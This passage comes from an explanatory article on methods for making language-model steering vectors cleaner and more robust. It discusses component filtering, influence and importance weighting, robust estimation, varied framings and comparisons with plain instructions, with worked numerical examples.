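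The reported improvements are modest. Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much steering increased the share of responses showing each one. The ordinary difference-of-means vector increased it by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Filtering increased it by an average of 19.0 to 23.3 points, depending on whether they kept 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 features. The best filtered setting for each behaviour beat the ordinary vector in five of the six, but choosing the best of four results favours the filtered method. With 50 test prompts per behaviour, a difference of 4 points is two responses.

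In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, the researchers name the components before deciding what to discard. Their autoencoder has only 16 features. When they contrasted medical questions and answers with general instructions, they obtained separate components for cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and the word "patients". To measure consistency, they had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each response, then compared the names. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the medical difference of means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the selected components.

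The selection accounts for part of this advantage, since the researchers kept only components that judge models rated as relevant and easy to describe. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen activation differences also improved consistency, though usually by less. A vector can also be consistent without capturing the right concept; one that always introduced the word "patients" would score very well.

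Someone still has to decide which components belong to the concept. For example, talk of research studies is essential to a vector for medical science but a confound in a vector for bedside medicine. The components can also overlap, so subtracting an unwanted component may remove part of a wanted one. The researchers claim only that the components have distinguishable effects on the model's output, not that they are orthogonal.

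### Weighting examples by influence

A researcher can change how much each example counts without altering the activations. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use influence functions to find the examples that express the concept clearly, then give those examples more weight. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a given example had slightly more weight in the model's training.

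Their method starts from a set of short prompts, each with one continuation that contains the concept and one that doesn't. For a vector about giraffes, a sentence about seeing something tall might continue with a giraffe or with a cloud. For each candidate example, the method estimates how much extra training on it would favour the first continuation over the second. The estimate corrects for changes that would broadly disturb the model's other predictions. At each layer, the researchers standardise the scores $I_i$ and turn them into weights,

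$$w_i = \frac{\exp(I_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(I_k/\tau)}.$$

A high temperature $\tau$ weights the examples nearly equally, while a low one puts most of the weight on a few. The method then fits an affine map for each layer to the weighted activations, instead of adding a difference of means.

The method worked best for suppressing toxicity. When Dixon and colleagues added the weights to LinEAS, an existing method that fits all the layers together, the share of continuations that a judge model classified as toxic fell from 9.5% to 1.8% in Gemma 2 2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% in Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions did not change. For objects such as balloons and churches, the same weights raised the share of responses about the object from 29% to 42% in Llama, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 50% to 41%. With another way of fitting the maps, the weighted version failed completely on objects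 in Llama and left the model barely able to predict ordinary text. Results on TruthfulQA were mixed.

The weights depend on the short prompts that define the concept. These prompts are a second set of contrast prompts, with their own confounds. If the concept continuations are all about animals in the wild, sentences about zoos will get too little weight, and the vector may lose that part of the concept. Weighting also cannot remove a feature that every positive example has and every negative example lacks, because every weighted average will still contain it.

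Methods that give outliers less weight have the same limit. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) replaced the ordinary mean with a robust estimate. With random corruption, the robust vector matched the one from clean pairs until about 40% of the data was corrupt. When the corrupt pairs all expressed one other behaviour, the vector could shift toward that behaviour, and in one case the robust estimate did too. A confound resembles this second kind of corruption because it shifts many examples in the same direction, and they don't look like outliers.

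### Weighting topics to match deployment

Importance weighting addresses covariate shift, a difference between the mix of prompts used to build the vector and the deployment mix. Suppose topic $t$ has a share $p(t)$ of the contrast pairs and $q(t)$ of the deployment prompts, and that the concept shifts activations by $d(t)$. The average shift in deployment is

$$\sum_t q(t)\,d(t) = \sum_t p(t)\,\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}\,d(t).$$

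The right-hand side is an average over the contrast pairs, with each pair weighted by $w(t) = q(t)/p(t)$. Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) used this ratio to fit models under covariate shift, weighting each observation's contribution to the likelihood. The correction assumes that only the mix changes, so for steering, the advice prompts in the sample must be typical of those in deployment.

Take 100 contrast pairs, of which 80 are about coding and 20 are requests for advice, and a product whose users ask about coding 30% of the time and for advice 70% of the time. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a coding pair and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for an advice pair. The total weight is still 100, but 20 pairs now supply 70 of it. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision, falls to

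$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.375^2 + 20 \times 3.5^2} \approx 39.$$

Suppose the concept shifts activations by (1, 0, 0) in coding and (0, 1, 0) in advice, and that every positive prompt is longer than its partner, which adds (0, 0, 1). The unweighted vector is (0.8, 0.2, 1) and the weighted one is (0.3, 0.7, 1). Weighting gives the right average over topics for deployment, but the length component is still 1. If only the advice pairs differed in length, weighting would increase the length confound from 0.2 to 0.7.

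Weighting also can't make up for missing prompts. If a fifth of users paste in error messages and no contrast pair contains one, the weight would be 0.2 divided by zero, which is undefined. Having very few such pairs is a milder problem. If only one pair in 100 contained an error message, it would get a weight of 20, and anything peculiar to that pair would dominate the fifth of the vector that represents error messages.

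*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a standard way to limit such weights, the relative density ratio

$$w_\beta(t) = \frac{q(t)}{\beta\,q(t) + (1-\beta)\,p(t)},$$

which can never exceed $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights in the example are about 0.55 and 1.56. The effective sample size rises from 39 to 77, but the vector now reflects a mix of 58% coding and 42% advice, about halfway between the sample and deployment.

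The researcher may not need topic labels. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) lists several methods that estimate the ratio from the data. One of them, kernel mean matching, weights the training sample to resemble the test sample on many features at once. For steering, the test sample could be unlabelled prompts from user logs. Estimating the ratio from raw activations, which have thousands of dimensions, would be much harder than counting topics.

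Importance weighting has had mixed results in machine learning. According to *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), two earlier studies found that it did not improve highly flexible models, while a reply to them argued that it can help when the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting fits the truth. Shimodaira's analysis likewise favoured importance weights for misspecified models and equal weights for others. A single steering vector is closer to the misspecified case because it applies the same shift to coding prompts and advice prompts, even when different shifts would work better. The weights determine how it compromises between them.

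That argument is by analogy, and weights based on the mix of prompts in deployment appear to be untested on steering vectors. Influence weighting favors clear examples rather than those that resemble what users ask. GroupDRO is more similar to deployment weighting, but in the CARE experiments it weighted contexts by error and failed when the link between context and concept reversed. A direct test would compare vectors built with and without deployment weights on real prompts, at equal levels of disturbance.

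Even if the weights help, writing more prompts may be simpler. Adding 167 advice pairs to the original 100 would match the deployment mix without weighting or loss of precision. Weighting is more useful when examples are scarce, as with logged conversations or hand-labelled responses.

### More varied framings, or a plain instruction

Averaging over varied framings can reduce confounds that nobody has identified, without a projection that might delete part of the concept. Suppose each framing adds its own confound, equal in length to the concept's shift and orthogonal to both that shift and the other confounds. A vector from one framing then has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, and an average over five framings has a cosine of 0.91. A confound that all five share would remain in full.

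AutoLexSteer provides a small test of this. Its vectors to "bank" from words such as "treasury" and "lender" had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another. If the parts that differ are unrelated, averaging five such vectors should raise the cosine with their shared part from about 0.59 to 0.85. With the combined vector, the average score rose from 1.28 to 1.46 on sentences that called for the target. It also rose from 0.66 to 0.79 on sentences that called for a related word, even though the second test included more of those words. The combined vector scored 0.59 on related words that were not used to build it. The score on unrelated sentences rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.23.

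Using more framings and applying contrastive projection correct partly different faults, so a researcher could do both. The projection needs comparison prompts that vary in the confound, and a more varied prompt set is more likely to include them. Importance weighting could come last, once the vector for each topic is reasonably clean.

Instead of steering, one can simply ask the model for the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues compared their method with a one-sentence instruction to focus on the concept. On AxBench, the instruction scored higher than any steering method in all three models. AxBench suits prompting particularly well, because its judge rates almost exactly what the model was instructed to do. On the other three benchmarks, contrastive projection did better than the instruction in every model. In Gemma, the instruction scored 71.9 on TruthfulQA, 70.4 on personality and 76.7 on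 emotion, below even the ordinary difference of means. However, the researchers tuned the strength of each vector but used only one wording for the instruction, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Contrastive projection's lead over the instruction grew during 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B about five AxBench concepts. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with contrastive projection, from 91% to 71% with the instruction, and from 36% to 10% with the ordinary difference of means. The instruction's replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept, while the steered replies kept the concept but became less fluent.
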